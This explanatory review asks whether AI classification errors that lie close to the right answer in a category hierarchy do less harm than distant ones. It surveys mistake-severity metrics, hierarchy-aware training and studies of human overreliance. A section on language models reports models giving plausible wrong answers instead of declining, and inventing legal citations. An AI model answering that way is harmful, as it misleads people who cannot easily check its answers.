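# Are AI errors that lie close to the right answer less harmful than distant ones when people rely on AI recommendations?

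## How the distance of an AI error is measured, and what relying on it means

Many AI systems help people categorize things. They suggest a species for a photograph, a disease for a set of symptoms or a code for an occupation, and a person then decides whether to accept the suggestion. A wrong suggestion can be close to the right answer or far from it. For a photo of a house finch, a small North American bird, the AI might suggest "purple finch", which is a close relative, or it might suggest "truck". The question is whether close errors do less harm than distant ones when people rely on AI recommendations. Someone who accepts "purple finch" ends up nearly right, which is a reason to think close errors are less harmful. But "truck" is easy to reject, while a person may not notice that "purple finch" is wrong.

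Overall accuracy, the share of recommendations that are right, does not measure how far the wrong ones are from the right answer. An AI that mistakes every fifth bird for a closely related species and an AI that mistakes every fifth bird for a truck are both 80% accurate. Phelps (2023), in *Data accuracy for hierarchical classification*, gives an example with the kind of code that statistical offices use. If the true code is A022, accuracy treats predictions of A021 and A012 as equally wrong, although A021 is in the correct broader group, A02. Accuracy can also improve without the errors becoming much milder. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, looked at well-known image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that newer models made far fewer mistakes but the mix of mild and severe ones hardly changed.

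### Hierarchical distance

Measuring how far off a label is requires some arrangement of the labels, usually a category hierarchy, which is a tree that places narrower categories under broader ones. For the finch, a tree with five levels is enough: species, finch, bird, animal, thing. The hierarchical distance of a wrong label is the number of steps up the tree from the right label to the first category that contains both.

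| AI's label for the house finch | First category that contains both | Hierarchical distance |
|---|---|---|
| Purple finch | Finch | 1 |
| Mallard | Bird | 2 |
| Beagle | Animal | 3 |
| Truck | Thing | 4 |

Computer scientists call the shared category the lowest common ancestor, and Bertinetto and colleagues use its height in the tree as the severity of a single mistake. In an even tree like this one, that height equals the number of steps climbed. A wrong recommendation is a close error if the distance is small and a distant error if it is large, though no fixed number divides the two.

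Real hierarchies have more levels. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, count ranks in the biological taxonomy. For a photo of a green treefrog, they put another treefrog of the same genus at distance 1, a toad from a different family at 3 and a mouse at 5. *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (2026) applies the same method to drugs, using a standard tree of medication classes, and rescales the distance to run from 0 to 1. On that scale "purple finch" would score 0.25 and "truck" 1. *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes another measure, which counts every link on the path from one label to the other. That gives 2 for "purple finch" and 8 for "truck", provided "truck" also sits four steps below "thing". When all labels sit at the same depth in the tree, these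 measures all rank errors in the same order.

The order of the distances is safer to use than their numerical values. The tree gives no reason to treat "truck" as four times as wrong as "purple finch", and Bertinetto and colleagues advise reading the scale as logarithmic, because the number of categories a model could have confused grows exponentially with each step up. The values also depend on who drew the tree. If a level for perching birds were added between "finch" and "bird", the mallard would move from distance 2 to distance 3, even though the photo and the mistake were the same.

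Items that are close in the tree can look very different. The biological taxonomy, for example, groups dolphins with cows rather than with sharks. Bertinetto and colleagues note that such hierarchies reflect how things look but are not visual hierarchies as such. Distance in the tree also doesn't measure how hard an item is for a person to identify, since a blurred house finch is hard to name whichever label the AI suggests. Nor does distance alone determine how harmful an error is, because that depends on how the label is used. In *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025) point out that in work on DNA, calling a house cat a jaguar may be a better mistake than calling it a dog, but on a trail camera for animal control it may be a worse one.

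### Mistake severity and its flaw

Researchers summarize a whole model's errors by its mistake severity, which is the average hierarchical distance of its wrong answers. Bertinetto and colleagues proposed using it to measure progress in training models to make closer errors. Suppose two models each label 100 photos and each gets 20 wrong. Model A makes 15 errors at distance 1 and 5 at distance 4, while Model B makes 5 at distance 1 and 15 at distance 4. Both have the same accuracy, but Model A's mistake severity is 1.75 and Model B's is 3.25.

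- Model A: (15 × 1 + 5 × 4) / 20 = 35 / 20 = 1.75
- Model B: (5 × 1 + 15 × 4) / 20 = 65 / 20 = 3.25

Accuracy is 80% for both, so mistake severity supplies exactly what accuracy leaves out.

Suppose model A keeps its 20 errors and makes ten new ones, all at distance 1, on photos that it used to label correctly. Its severity improves from 1.75 to (35 + 10) / 30, or 1.5, even though its accuracy drops to 70% and it does no better on any photo.

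In *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) identified this flaw and showed that the average falls whenever the added errors are milder, on average, than the existing ones. The added errors can still be large. If model B also labelled ten house finches as beagles, each an error at distance 3, its severity would fall from 3.25 to about 3.17.

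Karthik and colleagues examined models that were supposed to make better mistakes and found that they still made about as many severe errors and had mostly added mild ones. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Garg, Sani and Anand, 2022) reports an extreme case from tests on iNaturalist-19, a set of photos covering 1,010 classes of organisms. A model with ordinary training was wrong on 36% of the photos, with a severity of 2.39. A model whose training gave heavy partial credit to related classes had a lower severity, 1.82, even though it was wrong on 75% of the photos.

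One fix is to average over all the photos, counting each right answer as zero. Karthik and colleagues prefer this version, and it ranks the finch models sensibly, with 0.35 for model A, 0.45 for its worsened version and 0.65 for model B. But Garg and colleagues object that the zeros dominate the average, so the model with fewer mistakes tends to score better, whatever those mistakes are. A model with only eight errors, all "truck", would score 0.32, better than model A.

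Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*, restate both problems and add that such averages depend on the height and shape of the tree. In the results of Bertinetto and colleagues, for example, the standard model had a severity of about 7 on a dataset with a tree of height 13, and about 2.4 on another with a tree of eight levels. Because the trees differ, these figures do not show that the model's errors were three times as bad on the first dataset. Severity figures are comparable only within one tree, and only between models that make the same number of errors.

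The same holds when people rely on the AI. If people do better with one AI than with another, and its errors are both closer to the right answer and fewer, either difference could explain the result. An experiment therefore needs matched accuracy, meaning that the AIs are wrong equally often and differ only in the kind of error they make. Models A and B were such a pair before A got worse.

### From the first answer to the final answer

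The harm from a wrong label depends on what a person does with it. In most experiments on reliance, participants first answer on their own, then see the AI's recommendation, and then give a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found this sequence in 20 of them. Each of the three steps can be right or wrong, which makes eight possible paths. The table shows these paths for the house finch, with "purple finch" as the AI's wrong recommendation. The path with all three steps wrong takes up the last three rows, because with many labels there are several ways to be wrong.

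| First answer | AI's recommendation | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| House finch | House finch | House finch | Acceptance of a right recommendation |
| House finch | House finch | House sparrow | Underreliance |
| House sparrow | House finch | House finch | Acceptance of a right recommendation |
| House sparrow | House finch | House sparrow | Underreliance |
| House finch | Purple finch | House finch | Detection and correction |
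| House finch | Purple finch | Purple finch | Overreliance |
| House sparrow | Purple finch | House finch | Detection and correction |
| House sparrow | Purple finch | House sparrow | Detection without correction |
| House sparrow | Purple finch | Purple finch | Overreliance |
| Purple finch | Purple finch | Purple finch | Overreliance, though the AI may have changed nothing |

Acceptance means giving the AI's recommendation as one's own final answer. Accepting a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Detection means recognising that a recommendation is wrong, which a person shows by rejecting it or by rating it as wrong. Correction also requires replacing the wrong recommendation with the right answer.

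In a yes-or-no task, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. With hundreds of bird species to choose from, a person can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Anyone can see that a finch is not a truck, for example, without being able to name the bird. Sometimes the picture doesn't contain enough information for anyone to name the species. Rayeed and colleagues note that some species can look identical in a single photograph, so a person might well distrust the AI's label and still have no way to find the right one.

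The simplest scheme in the review by Raees and Papangelis records each step only as correct or incorrect, and it treats any wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance. A participant who rejects the AI's wrong label, "purple finch", and writes "house sparrow", which is also wrong, would therefore count as overrelying on the AI. For comparing close errors with distant ones, it is better to record the label itself and to count overreliance only when the person adopts the AI's wrong label.

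The first answer matters because without it researchers can't tell what the AI contributed. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people tell apart the common cold, influenza and dengue fever with an AI's help. Their scheme uses only the cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI's advice wrong, or the reverse. In either case, the person can keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. When the first answer and the advice agree, the researchers draw no conclusion about reliance, because the person may just have kept their own view.

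That rule does not cover every case when the categories are fine-grained. Many people cannot name a house finch unaided, so their first answer and the AI's recommendation will often both be wrong, in different ways. The person who switches from "house sparrow" to "purple finch" has relied on a wrong recommendation, but has also moved from distance 2 to distance 1 in the five-level tree. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether a closer wrong answer is any better than a more distant one.

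*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two simpler measures of reliance. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far an answer on a continuous scale moves towards the advice. The switch fraction suits this question better because labels are not on a continuous scale, but on its own it does not separate good switches from bad ones.

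An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the two kinds of reliance need separate counts. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials, rejecting right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. This means they rejected about 28% of the right recommendations and 39% of the wrong ones, so they were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad and accepted about 61% of the AI's errors.

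In the same experiment, the combined share of trials in which people either followed right advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% with the plainest interface to 66.9% with the richest. Participants followed the AI more often but had not become better at spotting errors. Because the AI was right three times out of four, following it more often was enough to raise the score. Had the AI been right only one time in four, the same change in behaviour would have lowered it. People who behave identically can thus get different reliance scores from AIs of different accuracy, which is a second reason to keep accuracy equal when comparing close and distant errors. The photos should be equally hard as well, since Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise rely more heavily on AI advice as a task becomes more complex.

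## The case that close errors do less harm

People who think close errors do less harm give three reasons. First, a close error does less damage if someone accepts it. Second, it puts the person in the right part of the hierarchy, so they can find the right answer by comparing a few neighbours. Third, it resembles a human mistake, which people can understand and anticipate. One reason can fail while the others hold, because each depends on different assumptions about what the person knows and how the final answer is scored.

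### The cost of accepting a close error

The argument that close errors have milder consequences comes mainly from computer vision, and its usual examples involve machines that act on their own classifications. Bertinetto and colleagues point out that for a self-driving car, mistaking a lamppost for a tree matters much less than mistaking a person for a tree. In *How wrong is wrong?*, Manning, Pless and Szajnfarber give a military example, contrasting the confusion of two types of fighter aircraft with the confusion of a fighter and a passenger plane. Their advice is to "choose systems whose error profiles are tolerable in their context".

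A self-driving car's software acts on every label without human review, so the harm depends only on how serious each error is. When a person reviews the labels, the harm also depends on how often that person accepts the wrong ones. Suppose an employer decides that accepting a distant error, such as "truck", does four times as much harm as accepting a close one, such as "purple finch". If people accept 60 of every 100 errors of either kind, the distant errors do 240 units of harm and the close ones do 60. Close errors do less harm in total as long as people accept them less than four times as often as distant ones. The argument therefore holds even for someone who has no expertise and accepts every label, but it requires the two acceptance rates to be reasonably similar.

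It also needs a graded score. Lanus and colleagues calculate a simple one by subtracting the number of links between the two labels from the length of the longest path in the tree, then dividing by that length. In the five-level finch tree, "purple finch" earns 0.75 points and "truck" earns 0. If someone accepts 20 errors in 100 decisions and gets the rest right, the graded score is 95 with close errors and 80 with distant ones. The exact score is 80 in both cases, so it shows no advantage for close errors.

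Evaluators choose how much credit to give a close error, and Lanus and colleagues show that this choice can change which model scores higher. They invented two models that each label 200 of 1,100 items correctly. The "cautious" model errs by choosing labels that are too broad, like "bird" for a finch, while the "aggressive" model gives a specific label even when it is wrong. Under one of their more elaborate scores, the cautious model scores higher, 0.89 to 0.74, if most of the credit is near the bottom of the label tree, but the aggressive model scores higher, 0.98 to 0.96, if most of it is near the top. The bottom-heavy version even gives 0.58 to a model that always picks the most distant wrong label.

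### Building the hierarchy into a model

If close errors do less harm, developers have a reason to train models to make close errors rather than distant ones, but for years most did not. The newer image classifiers that Bertinetto and colleagues examined in 2019 made fewer mistakes than older ones, but the mistakes they did make were still "equally likely to be absurd or catastrophic". The ImageNet competition's organisers once reported a hierarchical measure of error, but dropped it because it ranked the competing models in the same order as plain accuracy did.

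Bertinetto and colleagues suspected that the training methods were partly to blame. During training, a loss function gives each answer a penalty, and the model is adjusted to reduce the total. The standard loss function, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the model gives the right label. If the right label is "house finch" and the model gives it a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.69 whether the other 50% went to "purple finch" or "truck".

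Their hierarchical version splits that probability into steps down the tree, from thing to animal, then to bird, finch and house finch. Each step has its own penalty, weighted by e^(−αh), where h is the depth of the category the step leads to and α controls how quickly the weights shrink with depth. With α at 0.5, the total penalty is about 0.09 when the other 50% goes to "purple finch", because only the last step is uncertain and it has a low weight. The penalty rises to about 0.42 if the 50% goes to "truck" instead, since the uncertain step is then the first one, which has a high weight.

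A second method, soft labels, changes the target that the model learns from. For a photo of a house finch, "house finch" gets the largest share of the target instead of 100%, its close relatives get a smaller share and trucks get very little. Lowering a setting called β spreads the target more widely. The table shows what both methods did on iNaturalist-19, the set of organism photos with an eight-level tree.

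| Training method | Top answer wrong | Mistake severity | Average distance of the five likeliest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.91 |
| Hierarchical loss, α = 0.1 | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.79 |
| Hierarchical loss, α = 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.16 | 1.81 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.58 |
| Soft labels, β = 10 | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.48 |

The large drops in severity came with many more errors, the pattern that Karthik and colleagues later criticised. At equal accuracy, severity fell by only 3% or 4%. The improvement was larger for the five most likely labels, which were on average 17% closer to the right answer with β at 30.

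The hierarchy also has to match how the pictures look. When Bertinetto and colleagues shuffled the categories at random, models trained on the scrambled hierarchy did much worse at keeping their errors close within it. This is a problem for the cost argument, because an organisation's costs may not follow appearances, and a hierarchy that reflects those costs may be hard for a model to learn.

A developer can also leave the training alone and change the decision rule, which turns the model's probabilities into a single recommendation. Karthik and colleagues revived an old rule of this kind, conditional risk minimization, which picks the label with the lowest expected distance from the truth. Suppose a model gives "truck" 40%, "house finch" 35% and "purple finch" 25%. The usual rule recommends "truck". The expected distances are:

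- Truck: 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.40
- House finch: 0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.85
- Purple finch: 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.95

The new rule recommends "house finch" because the bird labels support each other. But Karthik and colleagues proved that the rule never changes the top answer when the model gives it a probability above 50%, as modern networks often do. In their tests, the rule only slightly reduced the average distance of the top answer, but it improved the order of the labels further down the list much more.

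Some of these methods make a model's confidence figures unreliable, which a user might notice because many AI tools show such a figure next to the recommendation. Karthik and colleagues found this problem when training with widely spread soft labels. On a large subset of ImageNet, the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy was 57 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for ordinary training. A standard correction narrowed the gap to 11 points.

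More recent work uses models that learn from captions as well as labels. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025) tests CLIP, a model that compares a picture with a written description of each label and picks the best match. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions by answering questions drawn from the label hierarchy, such as how a cleaver looks different from a letter opener. The benefit was mostly fewer errors, with average accuracy over five datasets rising from 76.2% with CLIP's original descriptions to 78.5%. The remaining errors were only slightly closer to the right answer, with severity falling from 5.46 to 5.38 on ImageNet and from 1.22 to 1.19 on a set of 200 bird species.

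Liang and Davis also found that CLIP was already less prone to severe errors than classifiers trained only on ImageNet's labels. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) similarly reports that vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text, usually name a visually related species when they mislabel a bird. The 2019 finding about older classifiers may therefore understate how often today's users encounter close errors.

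None of these experiments included a person who could accept or reject a label. They measured how far the model's answers were from the truth, on the assumption that closer answers would serve people better.

### Correcting a close error

A close error can narrow the search for the right answer even after a person rejects it. Someone who rejects "purple finch" can open a field guide at the finches, but rejecting "truck" gives them no clue about the bird. Liu and Zhuang (2026) refer to this advantage in *H²EDL* when they write of "how recoverable" a model's mistakes are. Their classifier makes a separate decision at each branch of a tree of categories. On photos of aircraft it was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier, but 46.2% of its errors named the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% of the ordinary classifier's. The dataset has 100 aircraft variants from 30 manufacturers, or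 just over three each on average, so knowing the manufacturer can shorten the search a lot.

The difference was larger in *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025), which compares two classifiers of diatoms, a group of microscopic algae. One learned only the species names, and the other also learned the higher ranks. Each got 67 of 219 images wrong. The classifier that learned the higher ranks still got the genus right in 62 of its errors, compared with 45 for the other.

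A user who thinks a label is wrong could check its relatives first. The right answer would be among them 93% of the time with one diatom classifier and 67% with the other. But the user has to notice the error, know that this particular AI usually gets the genus right, and be able to tell the relatives apart. They need to know the AI's record because nothing about a wrong label shows whether it is close or distant.

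That last requirement is hard to meet. When Liu and Zhuang gave models the correct top-level category for images of skin lesions, accuracy on the exact diagnosis rose from about 57% to about 79%, so the models still got about a fifth of the cases wrong. *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) reports something similar for customs codes, the numbers that classify traded goods. Its system usually found the right broad section, and most of its remaining errors came from the finer distinctions further down. The paper concludes that success depends on "resolving subtle local rule boundaries among valid sibling candidates".

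These results are about models, and a customs officer or dermatologist may be better at telling neighbouring categories apart. But some supporters of closer errors assume that people struggle with this too. Bertinetto and colleagues justify soft labels partly as a model of a human labeller's uncertainty between closely related categories. If that is right, people may find it hard to choose from even a short list of neighbours. The correction argument therefore suits people who have some expertise, or a good reference book and time to use it.

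Unlike the cost argument, this one does not require a graded score. A person who corrects "purple finch" to "house finch" scores higher under exact scoring as well as graded scoring. If the person rejects "purple finch" but chooses another wrong finch, neither score improves. The speed of a correction may also matter, but only a measure that includes time would show it.

An AI could make the right label easier to find by listing several labels instead of one. Karthik and colleagues imagine a car's camera pointed at a pole, and argue that the list "pole, lamppost, tree" is better than "pole, person, building" because its wrong entries are closer to the truth. Hierarchy-aware methods improve such lists more than they improve the top answer, so they may do more for the correction argument than for the cost argument. However, none of the studies tested whether people could find the right label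 after seeing a wrong one; they inferred this from the wrong label's position in the hierarchy.

### Errors that resemble human slips

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, imagine two systems with almost the same accuracy, one that classifies bears as cats and one that classifies bears as books. They ask "which type of mistake is more acceptable to humans", and argue that models closer to humans are "inherently more trustworthy". People may recognise a familiar kind of mistake and know when to expect it. For example, a birdwatcher who has confused house finches with purple finches may check more carefully when an AI suggests either one.

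Regular errors are easier to anticipate, and *The Value of Being Wrong* found that errors are often regular. On new images, models tend to mistake a given category for the same wrong one. But regular errors aren't always close. If a model labelled every house finch as a truck, the error would be very easy to anticipate even though the label is far from correct.

An error that people would also make is not necessarily close to the right answer. Manning and colleagues graded the errors of two dog-breed classifiers by the genetic distance between the breeds. They acknowledge that some distantly related breeds look alike, so their method heavily penalizes an understandable confusion. To test whether an AI errs as people do, researchers need to compare its errors with people's.

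Xu and colleagues developed two measures for this. Misclassification agreement uses only the items that both the person and the AI got wrong. It asks how often they chose the same wrong label, then corrects for chance:

agreement = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

If a person and an AI both mislabel the same 100 photos and choose the same wrong label for 60 of them, and chance alone would produce 20 matches, their agreement score is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that they always made the same mistake. The other measure, class-level error similarity, compares their overall patterns of confusion, such as how often each takes bears for cats, and does not require them to have labelled the same photos.

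An older measure, error consistency, captures only whether two systems go wrong on the same items. It would not distinguish an AI that mistakes bears for cats from one that mistakes them for books if both failed on the same bears.

Xu and colleagues applied the measures to existing data in which people and models had classified distorted images. Two models tended to make the most similar errors, followed by two people, while a person and a model usually made the least similar errors. The comparison is less certain because some images were so distorted that people were probably guessing. Still, the result counts against the familiarity argument, because it suggests that ordinary image models do not make especially human mistakes.

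Training can bring models closer to human judgements of similarity. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called AligNet, which uses these judgements rather than a ready-made tree. People see three pictures and pick the odd one out. The researchers fitted a "teacher" model to these choices, used it to pick the odd one out in a very large number of new triplets, and then trained other models to reproduce its choices.

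The researchers tested the models on a new set of human choices. For triplets from very different categories, the original models matched the majority's choice 36% to 57% of the time. After the training, they matched it 66% to 69% of the time, more often than individual people did (62%). The gains were generally smaller for fine distinctions within a category. One of the original models had represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their texture, colour or background. After the training, it represented lizards as closer to other animals.

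Such a change should make absurd errors rarer, and the models also became more accurate on several tests. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photos that models tend to get wrong and people find easier, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the work as a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". But the evidence for "trustworthy" is indirect, because the 473 people who supplied the new similarity judgements compared pictures, and none of them used a model's recommendation to label anything. In their preprint, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) also caution that human judgement has flaws, so a perfect match with people may not always be desirable.

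The familiarity argument holds only if the person already knows which things are easy to confuse. An experienced birdwatcher does, but a beginner may find "purple finch" no more suspicious than any other bird name. The person must also use the AI repeatedly, since the benefit lies in learning when to rely on it. A graded score for one decision would miss that benefit. A better test would count how often people accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones over a series of decisions.

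Xu and colleagues ran no such test. They argued from the similarity of the errors that trust would increase. *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning*, a position paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reviews evidence that people understand and trust AI more easily when it reasons as they do. It also reports a survey in which many users called this "essential" whenever the AI's reasons matter to them. But people who want such an AI may still rely on it badly. One user study did give people decision aids with human-like errors, and its results belong with the evidence on trust.

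## The case that close errors do more harm, and the case that distance is not what matters

Some critics argue that close errors do more harm, even though each one is milder, because people may overlook mistakes that seem natural to them. Others think the harm depends on whether people can predict an error or check it with little effort, rather than on its distance from the right answer.

### Why close errors may slip through

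Even if each close error does less harm than a distant one, close errors can do more harm in total if people accept them far more often. Suppose that a distant error does four units of harm and a close one does one, as in the earlier example, and that people accept 60 of every 100 close errors but only 5 of every 100 distant ones. For every 100 errors of each kind, the close ones then do 60 units of harm and the distant ones do 20. These acceptance rates are invented, and measured rates belong with the evidence on detection. Psychologists have found a similar pattern outside AI.

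When researchers ask people "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most answer "two", even if they know the ark was Noah's. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) trace this "Moses illusion" to experiments published in 1981. Participants in those experiments fell for about 52% of such questions despite knowing the right name. When the experimenters used "Nixon", a name with no connection to the story, the illusion disappeared.

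According to *The Moses illusion*, the best-supported explanation is that readers first compare the question loosely with what they know, then inspect it carefully only if something seems not to fit. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received divine commands involving water, so readers notice nothing odd and don't look more closely. The wrong label "purple finch" could go unnoticed in the same way under a photo of a small reddish bird.

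Speckmann and Unkelbach tested how persistent the illusion is in four experiments with 914 people. Participants answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term. The instructions warned that some questions might have no answer, and every question included the option "can't say". In the first experiment, people still fell for 49% of the altered questions. Ignorance explains part of this, because a separate group could supply the right terms only about 70% of the time.

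A bonus of up to €12 made little difference. The number of altered questions people fell for dropped from 9.6 to 8.1 out of 20 in one experiment and from 8.2 to 7.5 in a repeat, though the second drop could be chance. Across both experiments, people with more money at stake skipped more questions but gave no more right answers.

The comparison with AI advice is imperfect because "Moses" is a detail in a question about something else, whereas an AI's label is exactly what the person has to judge. One of the 1981 experiments is closer to reviewing a label. Participants read statements that began with the wrong name and judged them true or false. Asking for a judgement roughly halved the error rate, but participants still accepted about 27% of the statements as true.

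Close errors may also occur where people are least able to catch them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examines data from 2,571 people who labelled 10,000 images. Three people were all wrong about the same image 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. If each person mislabelled 5% of the images, for example, all three would be wrong about roughly one image in 205, rather than one in 8,000. A second opinion from a colleague would therefore help less than it would if people's errors were independent.

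Those were all human errors, however. The argument works only if the AI also goes wrong on the images that people find hard, and suggests one of the labels they are torn between. Xu and colleagues found that a person and an image model usually made less similar errors than two people did, so AI and human errors probably overlap only partly.

### Plausible answers from language models

Research on language models gives more direct evidence that people miss plausible errors. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text-editing tasks. They sorted the answers into right, wrong and avoidant (refusals and replies that do not answer the question). Models trained to follow instructions gave more right answers than earlier models, but they rarely avoided a question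 and often gave a plausible wrong answer instead.

In a separate study, people judged whether the models' answers were right and often approved wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. They were reliable judges only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, two tasks where an answer is simple to verify. The models came out between 2020 and 2023, so their error rates are out of date, but the way people judged the answers is still relevant.

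Closeness to the right answer is only one of the things that can make an error plausible. An invented court case in perfect legal prose, for example, may have nothing to do with the right answer. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features, and they accepted wrong answers as credible if they were well written. These findings support the view that people miss plausible errors.

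People who miss an error also get no warning about the next one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read an AI's reasoning, some of it flawed. Those who overlooked a flaw agreed with the AI and trusted it almost as much as when its reasoning was sound. Omissions were the hardest flaws to detect.

Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, use ease of detection to judge the risks of an AI system before anyone builds it. They studied 774 examples of AI use, including 261 harmful cases, and produced seven grids for rating a proposed system. One grid compares how easy the system's errors are to detect with how much effort they take to deal with. A spelling mistake is easy to spot, while a wrong step count on a fitness tracker is hard to spot but usually harmless. If errors are both severe and hard to detect, Saxena and colleagues recommend a comprehensive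 plan to limit the risk.

Their example of a high-risk use is drafting legal motions with ChatGPT. Invented citations look like real ones, so a lawyer has to verify every citation, which can cancel out the time saved. The researchers based the grids on their judgement of past cases and did not measure how often people catch each kind of error. Still, the grids show why a rare error can matter so much, since people who cannot tell which answers are wrong have to check all of them.

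Supporters of close errors can reply that detection is only half the job. The comparison of 60 units of harm with 20 counted only the errors that people accepted, and ignored what they wrote after rejecting one. Suppose that harm rises by one unit with each step up the finch tree, and that people end up as follows after 100 wrong recommendations of each kind:

| What people do | After "purple finch" | After "truck" |
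|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's label | 60 | 5 |
| Correct it to "house finch" | 20 | 30 |
| Choose another wrong label | 20, all finches at distance 1 | 65, all birds at distance 2 |
| Total harm | 60 × 1 + 20 × 1 = 80 | 5 × 4 + 65 × 2 = 150 |

The distant errors now do more harm, although people notice nearly all of them and correct more of them. This result depends on how people guess after rejecting "truck". If they ask an expert or leave the label blank instead, the advantage of the close errors could disappear.

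The supporters can also point out that the Moses illusion can be weakened. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite research showing that expertise reduces it, so an experienced birdwatcher may be less easily fooled by "purple finch". *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports that a hard-to-read font made people more likely to notice the wrong name, but also less likely to correctly answer questions that contained no error. Similarly, a general warning to be suspicious of an AI could reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

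### When a close error is the dangerous one

Hierarchical distance can also be a poor measure of the harm from accepting an error. The death cap, a deadly mushroom, and Caesar's mushroom, which people eat, both belong to the genus *Amanita*. In a tree of species, confusing them is an error at distance 1. Under the simple graded score used for the finches, an AI that labelled a death cap as Caesar's mushroom would get 0.75 points, and one that labelled it as a truck would get none. Yet only the first error could lead someone to eat the death cap.

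The distance between two answers is also the same in both directions, but the harm from confusing them is not. If the AI labels a Caesar's mushroom as a death cap, the forager loses a meal, but the opposite mistake could kill them.

People who think close errors are less harmful can answer that this is the wrong hierarchy. A hierarchy for foragers could put edible and deadly mushrooms on separate branches near the top, which would make mistaking a deadly mushroom for an edible one a distant error. This answer is reasonable, but those who give it concede that closeness in a ready-made hierarchy does not guarantee low harm. Models may also struggle to learn a hierarchy for foragers, because deadly and edible species can look alike.

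Another solution is to use a broader label. Saxena and colleagues describe image recognition systems that labelled female doctors as nurses. The two jobs are close in most hierarchies of occupations, but the error repeats a stereotype. They suggest labelling both groups "medical professionals". An app for foragers could answer "*Amanita*, some species deadly" when it is unsure. That answer is safer, but it doesn't tell the forager which species they have found.

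### Errors that people can predict

If the harm depends on what people do with an error, whether they know when to expect one may matter more than how close it is to the right answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies this through an AI's error boundary, which separates the inputs the AI answers correctly from those it gets wrong. Users form their own idea of this boundary from experience. Where that idea is mistaken, they rely on the AI too much or too little.

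Bansal and colleagues expected two properties to make a boundary easier to learn. One is parsimony, meaning that a short rule describes the errors. "It fails for older patients with high blood pressure" is shorter than a rule that also includes younger patients with low blood pressure. The other is low stochasticity, meaning that the rule reliably separates errors from right answers. If the AI fails for only 90% of the patients the rule describes, a user who always follows the rule will reject some good advice. A boundary can also seem random when the user or the AI has information that the other lacks, such as medical details. The researchers also expected people to learn more slowly when each case has more features.

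They tested these ideas with a game on an online work platform, assigning 25 workers to each condition. Objects passed along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a "compute" button, which supplied the right answer but paid nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not judge the objects themselves and could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

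On average, workers improved with practice. One worker played a version in which Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

Workers scored higher when all of Marvin's errors followed one rule, a combination of two features such as red and square, than when they followed two such rules. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. The researchers also varied how reliably the rule predicted errors. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, workers still improved over time. When Marvin failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of the others, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50%.

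The payments may partly explain that last result. A loss is four times as large as a gain, so accepting pays off on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. Marvin was right 85% of the time for objects outside the rule, so accepting earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. Workers who cautiously pressed "compute" on those objects therefore gave up very little. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to screen out people who weren't trying, so the results may overstate how easily a typical user learns.

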